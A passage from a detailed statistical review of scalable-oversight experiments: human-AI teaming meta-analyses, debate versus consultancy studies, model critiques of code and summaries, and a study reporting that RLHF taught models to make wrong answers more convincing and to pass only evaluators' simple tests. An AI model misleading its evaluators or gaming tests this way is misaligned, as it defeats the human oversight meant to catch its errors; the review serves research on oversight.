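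The earlier participants also had more practice. Each answered 100 questions with one model, learned the correct answer to each, and sent the researchers pages of notes. People in Study 1 had four questions, typically spent about seven minutes on each, and learned about the model's tendencies mostly from a tutorial. They received the earlier group's techniques as written advice, which may be a poor substitute for practice.

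Payment is a less likely explanation. The earlier participants earned an hourly rate with no reward for accuracy. In Study 1, half the participants knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI model became more accurate by imitating their strategies, and this made no significant difference. In the second wave of Study 2, participants earned $15 for each correct answer, but accuracy stayed at about 75%.

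The two projects' findings are compatible if assistance works best when people already know something about the subject or have time to learn a model's weaknesses. Study 1 shows that the earlier success doesn't necessarily extend to novices who have neither advantage. Researchers could test whether knowledge or time matters more by repeating the full earlier procedure, with feedback and 100 questions per person, on subjects as obscure as Lojban.

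### What meta-analyses add

A meta-analysis combines many experiments, so it depends less on the particulars of any one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

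On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

One of the pooled experiments used the same procedure for several tasks. People scored 55% at spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 69%. People scored 81% at identifying birds, the AI scored 73%, and the two together scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

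Study 1 by Recchia and colleagues fits the usual pattern for a stronger AI. Bowman and colleagues' result is more unusual because their participants were weaker on average than the model at its best, yet still improved on its performance. However, their participants could cross-examine the model, whereas most of the pooled experiments gave people a fixed recommendation.

The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts, but this does not show that expertise is irrelevant. The wider of the two confidence intervals runs from −0.51 to 0.04, so a moderate difference could exist in either direction. The experts and non-experts were also mostly in different experiments, with different tasks and AI systems. If researchers give doctors harder cases than they give crowdworkers, the two groups may appear to benefit equally even though they would not on the same cases.

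The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find papers and extract the numbers, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results because few experiments measured how well the AI did by itself. Without that measurement, an oversight study can't show whether the human supervisor added anything.

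Vaccaro and colleagues found that crowdworkers benefited less from AI than other participants did (p < 0.001). This matters because the field recruits so many crowdworkers, but the reason for the difference is unclear. Other participants may know more, care more about the task or have taken part in different kinds of experiment. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the comparison as exploratory, and they checked the agents' work by hand on only 30 papers per stage.

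They also found that smaller experiments reported larger gains over people working alone (p < 0.001), as they had in 2024. This may be because small studies with disappointing results are less likely to be published. The pattern was not significant in comparisons with whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

### Comparing experts and novices as overseers

Few experiments compare people with different kinds of expertise on the same oversight task. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its 36 participants each supervised an AI coding agent on several Python tasks. The agent sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed its checks, and sometimes code that passed them but had a hidden defect.

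Participants readily noticed visible failures but often missed hidden defects while remaining highly confident, because they ran only generic checks or misread the evidence of a fault. Participants who were more proficient in Python oversaw the agent more effectively, but experience with AI agents had no such association. This suggests that subject knowledge helped more than familiarity with the tools. However, proficiency cannot be assigned at random, and good programmers may also be more careful. The sample of 36 people is also too small to rule out a link with agent experience, since a correlation of zero in a sample that size is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3 in either direction.

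This pattern is discouraging for scalable oversight because human supervisors will lack subject knowledge when a model surpasses them. It also makes novices reasonable participants for testing oversight methods. If programmers catch defects mainly because they can program, a study of good programmers would overstate how well a method works on code that nobody fully understands.

Subject experts can also be poor overseers because they spend too much time checking. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study of co-design workshops, asked people with knowledge of the subject to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most of them initially graded every test themselves and compared their marks with the AI's. This may well catch errors, but it uses up the time the AI was supposed to save. Some groups became more selective, for example by concentrating on tests with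 zero or full marks, where they expected the AI to be less reliable. Choosing what to check was a separate skill from knowing how to grade, and an experiment cannot measure it if the researchers tell participants to check every answer.

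## Debate studies with human judges

Debate could spare overseers some of this checking, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's mistakes. Irving and Askell called for experiments on it in 2019. Two papers from 2022 found that debate did not help people reach the truth, and four later ones found that it did. But almost everything else about the experiments also changed, including who argued, who judged, what the judges could see and what researchers compared debate with.

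### The null results of 2022

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text wrote one argument for the right answer to a multiple-choice question and another for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text then tried to pick the right answer, and the arguments did not help them. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a round of counter-arguments. Judges still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

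Judges in both experiments could look at the text for 90 seconds, so the experiments tested whether arguments add anything to a quick skim. A judge who trusts the skim has little reason to study the arguments. The follow-up concludes that debate is not a helpful format for such questions. That conclusion is fair for these two designs, although a non-significant difference can't rule out a small benefit.

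### Michael and colleagues hide the text

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used questions from the same collection, QuALITY, but did not let judges see the story. Judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. They could question the debaters and decided when to end the debate.

The study had 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one consultant argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. The consultant could write twice as much per round as each debater, so judges had the same amount of text to read per round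 in both conditions.

Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates were also about a third shorter. But the team did not collect the two kinds of session in parallel. Debates began in February 2023, consultancy was only developed in June, and the group of participants changed in between. By the time the team was holding regular feedback sessions, participants had plenty of experience with debates but were still learning how to handle a consultant. This may have favoured debate, although the people who took part in the consultancies had already spent months on the general task.

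The mix of judges matters because a few people did much of the judging. The two best judges decided 36 debates, nearly a quarter of the total, and got them all right. The others were right in about 80% of theirs. Picking out the best two afterwards exaggerates how good they were, but if they judged a smaller share of the consultancies, their skill would explain some of debate's advantage. The judges also necessarily knew which condition they were in, and several were researchers with a stake in the result.

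### Rechecking the p-value

The published percentages fit 130 correct judgments out of 154 debates and 71 out of 96 consultancies. A standard test of those proportions gives p = 0.043. If one more debate had been judged incorrectly, p would have been 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from almost exactly zero to 21 percentage points.

The test treats all 250 sessions as independent, though each person judged about eight debates and five consultancies on average. The result is so close to the significance threshold that a design effect of 1.07 would make it non-significant. However, if someone judges in both conditions, their general skill cancels out of the comparison.

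Michael and colleagues checked this with a mixed-effects model that has one random effect for each judge's overall skill and another for how that skill differs between conditions. The p-value rose only to 0.0487. If it comes from the usual large-sample approximation, it is slightly too low. A t-distribution with 18 degrees of freedom, which accounts for there being only 19 judges, would give about 0.06.

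The model also leaves out the questions, stories and debaters. The researchers checked questions and stories separately and found that outcomes varied about as much within a single question or story as overall, so neither seems to have had much influence. They report no such check for debaters. A strong debater who appears in many sessions could shift one condition's average, just as a strong judge could.

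None of these corrections changes the estimate of 10 points. They show that the label "significant" adds little here, since p-values of 0.04 and 0.06 are nearly equally strong evidence. The study gave good reason to think debate might beat consultancy, but its estimate of the size of the advantage was imprecise.

### Khan and colleagues replace the debaters with AI

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, kept the hidden stories and the marked quotations but used GPT-4-Turbo as debater and consultant. They recruited 30 judges, trained them, and kept 21. They selected judges who agreed with one another and explained their decisions well, to avoid choosing people for getting the right answers.

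The main test had 953 judgments on 47 questions. Judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. Each method had a static version, in which judges read a finished transcript, and an interactive version, in which they could question the AI. Judges were more accurate with debate in both versions (p = 0.001 and p = 0.048). In a separate set of judgments, judges saw only the question and two answers, and were right 60% of the time.

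This result is much sturdier than the earlier one. Wrong answers made up 161 of the 953, which implies that debates and consultancies each supplied roughly half the judgments. Treating them as independent gives a standard error of 2.4 points for the 10-point difference. Suppose instead that debate's advantage varied with a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and 11 across judges. The standard error would then be

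$$\sqrt{2.4^2 + \frac{20^2}{47} + \frac{11^2}{21}} \approx 4.5$$

points, and the difference would still be more than twice that.

The test also followed seven smaller experiments with the same judges and different questions. Debate did better in every experiment that included both methods, although the team kept changing its prompts and models. In the early rounds, debate transcripts were longer because two debaters wrote more than a single consultant did. The researchers then doubled the consultant's word limit, so length does not explain the final result.

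### What a comparison with consultancy measures

Consultancy is a demanding control because the adviser is assigned to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a model might learn to argue for whatever its raters will accept. In their study, judges were right 74% of the time overall and about 60% of the time when the consultant was dishonest, which implies that they were right about 88% of the time when the consultant was honest.

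With those two figures, it is possible to estimate how judges would do with a more reliable adviser. If the adviser is right a share $q$ of the time, the expected accuracy is

$$88q + 60(1-q) = 60 + 28q$$

percent. At $q = 0.5$ this gives 74%, and at $q = 0.87$ it equals debate's 84%. An adviser who was right nine times out of ten would do slightly better than debate, even if judges trusted it no more than they trusted the consultants in the study. They could do better still by copying its answer every time.

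The finding that debate beats consultancy therefore applies when the judge has no idea whether the model is being truthful, the case that worries people who work on scalable oversight. It doesn't mean that debate beats asking a good model. But judges who expect an adviser to be right 90% of the time would be easier to fool on the other 10% of questions, which may be the ones that matter most.

Consultancy can be worse than no help when judges are scored on their confidence as well as their accuracy. Michael and colleagues scored judges by the logarithm (base 2) of the probability they gave the right answer, minus a small penalty for each extra round. Someone who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates but −1.24 in consultancies, and the penalty accounts for at most about 0.2 of that. Judges with a human consultant were right three-quarters of the time, but they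 were so confident when wrong that they would have scored better on average by saying 50% and stopping at once.

### Rahman and colleagues add prior beliefs

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already have opinions, as they rarely do when judging questions about an unfamiliar science-fiction story. Judges decided whether each claim was true or false before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with GPT-4o. From 650 candidates, the researchers selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about the disease and 34 with skeptical ones. After quality checks, they had 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

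| Judges' beliefs | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points (p < 0.01) |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (p = 0.2) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points (p < 0.01) |

Debate's overall advantage is fairly secure. It is about 3.2 standard errors from zero if sessions are treated as independent, and it would stay significant if the intraclass correlation between one person's judgments were as high as about 0.2. However, participants completed an average of 8.8 debates but only 6.6 consultancies. There were 448 sessions of each, which implies that about 68 people took part in consultancies and only about 51 in debates. If the people who dropped out were weaker judges, debate would look somewhat better than it was.

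In this study too, the comparison depends on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges chose the correct answer in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% with an incorrect one. By the same reasoning, consultancy would have matched debate if the consultant had been right about 70% of the time.

### The error of comparing significance levels

Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped judges with mainstream beliefs the most. The benefit was statistically significant for them but not for skeptical judges. This doesn't establish that the two groups differ, and the same is true of the two waves of Recchia and colleagues' second study.

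Suppose one group gains 10 points and another gains 9, each with a standard error of 5. The 10-point gain is significant (p = 0.046) and the 9-point gain is not (p = 0.07), but the groups differ by only 1 point. To compare two effects $d_1$ and $d_2$ from separate groups, researchers should calculate

$$z = \frac{d_1 - d_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}$$

and ask whether $z$ is further from zero than 1.96. The denominator is larger than either standard error alone, so it takes more data to show that two effects differ than to show that one of them exists.

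For the COVID-19 study, the gaps of 15.2 and 4.7 points have standard errors of about 4.4 and 4.5. The gaps differ by 10.5 points, with a standard error of 6.3, which gives $z \approx 1.7$ and p ≈ 0.10. Rahman and colleagues ran a better version of this test, with a random effect for each participant, and got p = 0.13. They say the result suggests that debate may equalize performance across the two groups, but it is also compatible with debate helping both groups equally.

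Skeptical judges in the debate condition finished 4.7 points more accurate than those in the consultancy condition, but they were already 2.7 points more accurate before hearing from any AI. Debate then raised accuracy by 7 points and consultancy by 5, so only about 2 points of the gap arose during the sessions. For mainstream judges, nearly all of the gap between the two conditions arose during the sessions.

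### Carro and colleagues: 507 people in five experiments

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recruited about 690 people through Prolific and kept 507 after excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Each participant saw a pair of statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror-image molecules or exascale computers. They chose the one they thought was true, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single copy of the model instead.

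Each participant judged only one session, so the single-judge experiments don't count the same person twice. But the 507 participants were split across five experiments, which left few in each. There were 92 in the main debate condition, 80 in consultancy and 89 in a debate condition that ended with a question on a related topic. The percentages for the last two experiments, in which people discussed the debate with others, imply 127 and 105 participants. The five figures add up to 493, which leaves 14 people unaccounted for.

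Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while consultancy moved it from 51.3% to 48.8% (p = 1.0). Both p-values include a Holm correction, which raises p-values, up to a maximum of 1, to account for multiple tests. Before the correction, the evidence for the debate gain was stronger. After debate, 23 people changed their answer, 19 to the right one and 4 to the wrong one. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time.

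The paper summarises these results as "Debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not", which again sets a significant result beside a non-significant one. Compared directly, final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a difference of 9 points (95% confidence interval from about 6 points worse to 24 points better with debate, p ≈ 0.25). With groups of this size, the study would have 90% power only if the true difference were about 25 points or more.

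### Unequal starting points

Comparing final accuracy is arguably biased against debate, because its judges started 10 points behind. Comparing the changes in accuracy adjusts for this. Accuracy rose by 16.3 points with debate (standard error about 5) and fell by 2.5 points with consultancy (standard error about 7.3). The difference between these changes is 18.8 points ($z$ ≈ 2.1, p ≈ 0.03).

But comparing gains is unfair in the other direction, because a group that starts with more wrong answers has more to correct. Even if people guessed again at random, their accuracy would tend to rise from 41% towards 50%. The lower start was partly due to who was in each group. Carro and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs about their topic. The debate condition came close, with 47 correct and 45 mistaken, but consultancy had 48 correct and 32 mistaken.

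It helps to separate the people who began with the right answer from those who began with the wrong one:

| Condition | Began wrong, ended right | Began right, ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Consultants corrected mistaken judges at least as often as debates did, but 44% of the initially correct judges switched to a wrong answer after consultancy, compared with only 11% after debate. If half of each group had started with the right answer, final accuracy at these rates would be about 62% for debate and 49% for consultancy, a difference of 14 points (p ≈ 0.045). This is probably the fairest of the three comparisons, but the p-value is not corrected for multiple tests, and even doubling it would put it well above 0.05.

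The COVID-19 study shows the same pattern. Among judges who started with the right answer and moderate confidence, 20% gave up that answer after a debate and 36% after a consultancy (p = 0.02). Debate and consultancy were about equally likely to correct judges who started with the wrong answer, whatever their initial confidence. In both studies, debate did better mostly because it kept more judges from giving up the right answer. This is to be expected, since nobody contradicts a consultant who argues for a falsehood.

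The same paper has more evidence on debate, because the people in its two discussion experiments also read a debate and gave a second answer before talking to anyone. Adding them to the main debate condition makes 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Of those who changed their answer, 58 moved to the right one and 25 to the wrong one (p < 0.001 without correction). The larger group starts close to 50%, so an unlucky start can't explain the rise. Its final accuracy is also clearly better than guessing. The 57.6% in the main condition alone is not, because its confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%.

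The extra 232 people hardly strengthen the comparison with consultancy, because consultancy still has only 80. With them included, the difference in final accuracy becomes 10 points (p ≈ 0.11). Recruiting another 200 people for consultancy would have tested the main claim better than adding any further debate condition. Running the conditions at the same time and with the same pay would also have helped. Participants earned an average of £11.48 an hour in consultancy and £16.93 in debate, partly because the researchers adjusted payments during the project.

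### Whether the gain carries over to related questions

In the 89-person condition, participants answered one question, read a debate about it, and then answered a different question on the same general topic. Someone who learned from a debate that supersonic airliners used to exist, for example, should find it easier to believe that one crashed in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% on the earlier questions and 58.4% on the later ones. Carro and colleagues write that the benefit of debate transfers across related subtopics.

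The test of whether 58.4% accuracy is better than guessing has a reported p-value of 1.0 after the Holm correction. Without the correction it would be about 0.14, so the data point towards a benefit but are too few to establish one. The confidence interval, which allows for people sharing topics, runs from 49% to 67%. A study would need about 370 judges to have 90% power to distinguish a true accuracy of 58.4% from guessing.

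The first and last questions were different, so the rise from 50.6% to 58.4% might have happened only because the last ones were easier. A control group that answered the last questions without reading a debate would show whether they were.

The other argument for transfer is that people did about as well on a related question (58.4%) as others did on the question debated (57.6%). The interval for that difference extends about 15 points in one direction and 13 in the other, so the data are consistent with the whole benefit disappearing when the question changes. An equivalence test with a margin of 5 points would be far from showing that the two results are equivalent. Transfer is a reasonable hypothesis, but this experiment provides little evidence for it and none against it.

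### Why the verdicts changed

Debate showed no benefit in 2022 and a benefit in 2023, but the studies tested different things. Parrish and colleagues tested whether judges who could skim the text did better with arguments than without them. The later studies compared two advisers with one, and none of them shows whether debate helps judges more than a quick look at the evidence alone.

Hiding the text is probably the most important change. Michael and colleagues suggested that their judges benefited when earlier ones had not because they could not see the story, could ask questions, and could let the debate run for as long as they liked. The later experiment with GPT-4-Turbo makes the last two reasons less convincing. Its debates always lasted three rounds, and judges who only read a transcript were as accurate as those who took part. Like the 2023 study, though, it hid the text from judges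 and gave them quotations they could trust.

Those quotations may also explain why accuracy after debate varies so much. It was 84% and 88% in the two studies that hid the story from judges, 70% on COVID-19 claims, where debaters cited reference sources, and 58% in the newest study, where judges had no verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right. The tasks and judges also differed, so four studies can't isolate the effect of verified quotations.

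The popular explanation that debate works better with more skilled debaters has less support than it seems to have. When Michael and colleagues replaced the human debaters and consultants with GPT-4, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. Michael and colleagues infer that more skilled debaters make debate better and consultancy worse. But neither the drop in accuracy for debate nor the rise for consultancy is significant by itself, and the difference between debate's 10-point lead with human debaters and its 2-point deficit with GPT-4 has a p-value of about 0.13. Khan and colleagues found a clearer trend in the same direction, mostly with AI models as judges. Their human judges were also less accurate in debates between weaker models.

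All four later studies selected their judges, whether for debating experience, agreement with colleagues, particular beliefs or passing an attention check. Selection affects judges' overall accuracy, but it favours debate only if good judges gain more from debate than from consultancy. The limited evidence suggests the opposite. In the 2024 study, accuracy varied more between judges in consultancy than in debate, because some judges were much better than others at resisting a dishonest consultant. Less carefully chosen judges might therefore have shown a larger gap between debate and consultancy.

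Either method can lead judges to abandon a correct belief they already held. This could happen to around half the judges in the newest study, but not to a judge who starts with no opinion about a story. It is still unclear whether debate works better or worse for people with strong beliefs, because the one study that selected judges by belief found no significant difference between its groups.

Chance may explain much of the apparent disagreement among the later results, which vary far more in significance than in size. In final accuracy, debate led consultancy by 10 points in each of the first three studies and by 9 in the fourth. If the true advantage were 10 points in every study, a study with 154 debates and 96 consultancies would find a significant difference only about half the time, and one with 92 debates and 80 consultancies only about a quarter of the time.

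The agreement among the four comparisons is weaker evidence than it looks. It leaves out the 2023 GPT-4 sessions, in which debate did slightly worse. The confidence interval for those sessions runs from about 15 points worse to 10 points better, so it just includes the advantage found in the four comparisons. All four also used a consultant who was wrong half the time, and a different rate would have changed all four results. Within those limits, the human evidence favours debate over a single adviser of unknown honesty, and most of that support comes from the studies of 2024 and 2025.

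| Study | Judges and sessions | Task | Comparison | Accuracy | Test of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, both papers | People with 90 seconds to read the text | Hard questions about long texts | No arguments | About the same | Not significant |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 judges; 154 debates, 96 consultancies | Questions about hidden stories, human debaters | Consultancy | 84% against 74% | p = 0.04, or 0.049 allowing for repeated judges |
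| Khan and colleagues | 21 judges; 953 judgments on 47 questions | Questions about hidden stories, AI debaters | Consultancy | 88% against 78% | p = 0.001 (static), p = 0.048 (interactive) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 judges; 448 sessions of each kind | COVID-19 claims | Consultancy | 70% against 60% | p < 0.01 |
| Carro and colleagues | 92 people in debate, 80 in consultancy, one session each | Claims about science and technology | Consultancy | 58% against 49% | p ≈ 0.25, or 0.045 after equalising starting points |

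## Artificial tasks and time limits

The later debate studies that used stories made judging difficult by not letting the judges read the story. Most oversight experiments need a similar restriction to make the task harder for the participants than it was for whoever wrote the answer key.

### Hiding, hurrying and planting

When researchers hide the source, participants depend on whatever the model tells them about it. Any method that passes on reliable information will then look useful, even if it wouldn't help someone who could look things up.

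The length of a time limit can determine whether a model's help appears useful. Suppose checking an answer takes 20 minutes unaided but only five with a model's critique. With a two-minute limit, nobody can finish, and the critique appears useless. With a ten-minute limit, only the people with the critique can finish, so it appears very valuable. With half an hour, both groups finish and are equally accurate, so the critique appears useless again, even though it saves 15 minutes per answer.

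Time limits also affect comparisons between people and models. In *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web research on Korean topics, four native Korean speakers had up to 30 minutes for each question. They answered 9 of 60 correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 26. The paper warns that these scores don't measure what people could do without a time limit.

Researchers can also plant errors in otherwise sound answers. They then know which errors participants should find, but these may differ from the ones a model makes by itself.

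### The share of wrong answers

Planting errors also lets researchers choose how many answers are wrong, and this can decide whether a method appears to help. Suppose a method raises detection of wrong answers by 20 percentage points, but makes people more suspicious, so they accept 5 points fewer of the right ones. If a share $w$ of the answers is wrong, overall accuracy changes by

$$20w - 5(1-w) = 25w - 5$$

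percentage points.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Gain on wrong answers | Loss on right answers | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points | 2.5 points | +7.5 points |
| 20% | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |
| 10% | 2 points | 4.5 points | −2.5 points |

The method and the people are the same in every row. Researchers have a good reason to make half the answers wrong, because if only ten of 100 were wrong, they would have to estimate detection from those ten. But a single accuracy figure from a balanced study doesn't apply to a system that is right 90% of the time. If the researchers report the two rates separately, readers can recalculate accuracy for the error rate they care about. That calculation assumes the two rates stay the same, but people who rarely see errors may stop looking for them.

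Accuracy also treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad. When a tenth of answers are wrong, the method would still be worth using if the first mistake did more than 2.25 times as much harm as the second.

### Critiques of summaries, 2022

For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of some aspect of a longer text. Some summaries were written by a language model, some by people writing honestly, and some by people who deliberately included a subtle flaw and recorded what it was. Six contractors worked on each question, one for each kind of summary with and without assistance. Those with assistance also saw eight critiques written by the model, which they could adopt or edit.

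Contractors found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the 18-point gain has a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 32. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of critiques valid when contractors had help and 73% when they didn't, so help did not noticeably lower the critiques' quality.

It is harder to say whether help improved judgment of the model's own summaries. With assistance, contractors found fault with 78% of these summaries, compared with 54% without it, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. There was no answer key for these summaries, so the lower ratings could reflect better judgment, excessive fault-finding or both.

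Saunders and colleagues chose longer texts for this experiment to see a larger effect. They set no time limit and told contractors to take long enough to cover every possible critique at least 90% of the time. But in an earlier version, contractors spent just over six minutes per summary whether they had eight critiques or none. Removing a time limit evidently doesn't guarantee a long or thorough check.

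The choice of task mattered too. The team first tested whether critiques helped people compare answers, using the combined judgment of five unassisted people as the reference. Human-written critiques produced a significant improvement, but the gains from model-written critiques were within noise. The researchers then switched to finding flaws, where they expected an effect to be easiest to measure. That was sensible for a proof of concept, but it means the well-known result concerns how many flaws people find. The evidence that model critiques help people choose the better answer is much weaker.

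### Inserted and natural bugs, 2024

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) turned to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to critique code written by ChatGPT. For comparison, contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python wrote their own critiques. The contractors could run the code and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each example, so they were not especially hurried.

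The researchers tested CriticGPT on bugs that contractors had inserted into code written by ChatGPT, and on ChatGPT's own mistakes. The latter came from cases where a rater had given the code a low score and described a clear problem.

| | Inserted bugs | Natural bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Contractors edited the code | ChatGPT made the error and a rater reported it |
| Difficulty for people | Harder to find | Easier to find |
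| Severity | Higher on average | Lower on average |
| CriticGPT's critique preferred to a person's | More than 80% of the time | 62.8% of the time |

The published interval for natural bugs, 60.5% to 65.1%, is only a 69% confidence interval. A 95% interval would be about 58% to 67%, which still excludes an even split. But CriticGPT's margin over an even split was less than half as large on natural bugs as on inserted ones.

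Part of the drop probably occurred because the first test more closely resembled CriticGPT's training, in which most examples contained inserted bugs. Before the researchers added a search step to produce longer critiques, CriticGPT tended to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT on natural bugs.

The selection of natural bugs also favoured the human reviewers, because a person had already caught them all. The selection of inserted bugs worked against the model, because contractors were supposed to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers did not strictly enforce this. It is therefore unclear which result better predicts performance on the errors that matter most for oversight, which are those a model makes naturally and nobody has noticed.

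McAleese and colleagues looked for errors in ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked a person to review the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second raters reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time.

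CriticGPT clearly found errors that people had missed, but comparing 24% with 6% doesn't fairly measure how many more it found. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers and the rest had no errors, the overall rate would also be 6%. Reviewers may also have accepted some complaints because the critique was persuasive.

### False alarms and choosing between solutions

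Every program in the two main tests contained a known bug, so an invented problem could make a critique worse but could not lead anyone to reject a sound program. This matters because CriticGPT's critiques contained many more invented bugs and trivial complaints than people's did. Critiques by people working with CriticGPT fell in between. Raters preferred these to critiques by people alone in 60.4% of comparisons, and preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those by people alone about as often, so on natural bugs adding a person mainly reduced false alarms.

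A less prominent experiment tested final judgments directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed all its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the one that worked. They could not run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference.

McAleese and colleagues suspect that their setup favored the solutions over the critiques. They sampled many solutions to find pairs that would challenge people, but only one critique of each solution. A stronger critic, or one with more attempts, might have helped. Even so, both OpenAI projects found that model critiques clearly helped people list flaws but did not clearly help them choose between answers. RLHF raters mostly choose between answers, so finding more flaws is only indirect evidence that they would provide better training data.

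### Wrong answers that became more convincing, 2024

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people check the answers of language models before and after RLHF on two tasks. In one, 35 freelancers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question from QuALITY, with the full text in front of them. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run tests.

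The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways. One reward model imitated earlier judgments of answers to QuALITY questions, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena. For programming, the model received a reward if its code passed the two simplest available tests.

| Training | Wrong answers accepted, before and after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|
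| QuALITY, task-specific reward | 41.0% → 65.1% | 71% (p = 0.003) |
| QuALITY, general reward | 46.7% → 70.2% | 76% (p = 0.003) |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 90% (p = 0.049) |

The models became barely more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. After the models were trained with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time overall, which is worse than guessing.

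The p-values come from comparing each person's error rate on the two models, which accounts for repeated judgments by the same person. The programming result still depends on ten people and about 100 wrong programs from each model. Treating those judgments as independent gives the 18-point rise a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 32 points.

Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong answers in most of their sample. This should not distort the figures in the table, because those cover only wrong answers. The researchers reweighted the judgments to match the natural mix when calculating overall approval and error rates.

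### Would slower or more skilled evaluators have noticed?

Reading a typical QuALITY text takes around 15 minutes. Evaluators used their full three minutes, so they could check a quotation or search for a name but had to rely on the model's argument for much of the rest. Programmers averaged 558 of their 600 seconds on programs from the trained model and 540 on the others. The experiment therefore shows that wrong answers became harder to catch in a short check. A group with an hour per answer might have caught both models' errors equally well, but the study had no such group.

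Evaluators' skill could also change the result. In a pilot, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. After training, some faulty programs passed every test their evaluator wrote. These programs also tended to be less readable, so evaluators relied more on those tests. A programmer who routinely tests unusual inputs would probably have caught more of them.

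Wen and colleagues did screen their participants, though. They dropped ten of the 45 freelancers they first hired for QuALITY, mainly for low accuracy or for agreeing blindly with the model, and ten of 20 programmers for cheating or carelessness. Had those people stayed, the trained models might have misled evaluators even more often. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary evaluators' ability and suggest doing so.

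The paper's defence of its time limits is that real raters are hurried too. Much human feedback comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a judgment. This argument works well for feedback from public voting sites, where three minutes may be generous. It is less convincing for paid specialists, such as the OpenAI contractors who took 50 minutes to review a piece of code. The result is most relevant to developers who train models on quick judgments of answers that take a long time to check.

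### The dispute over the training

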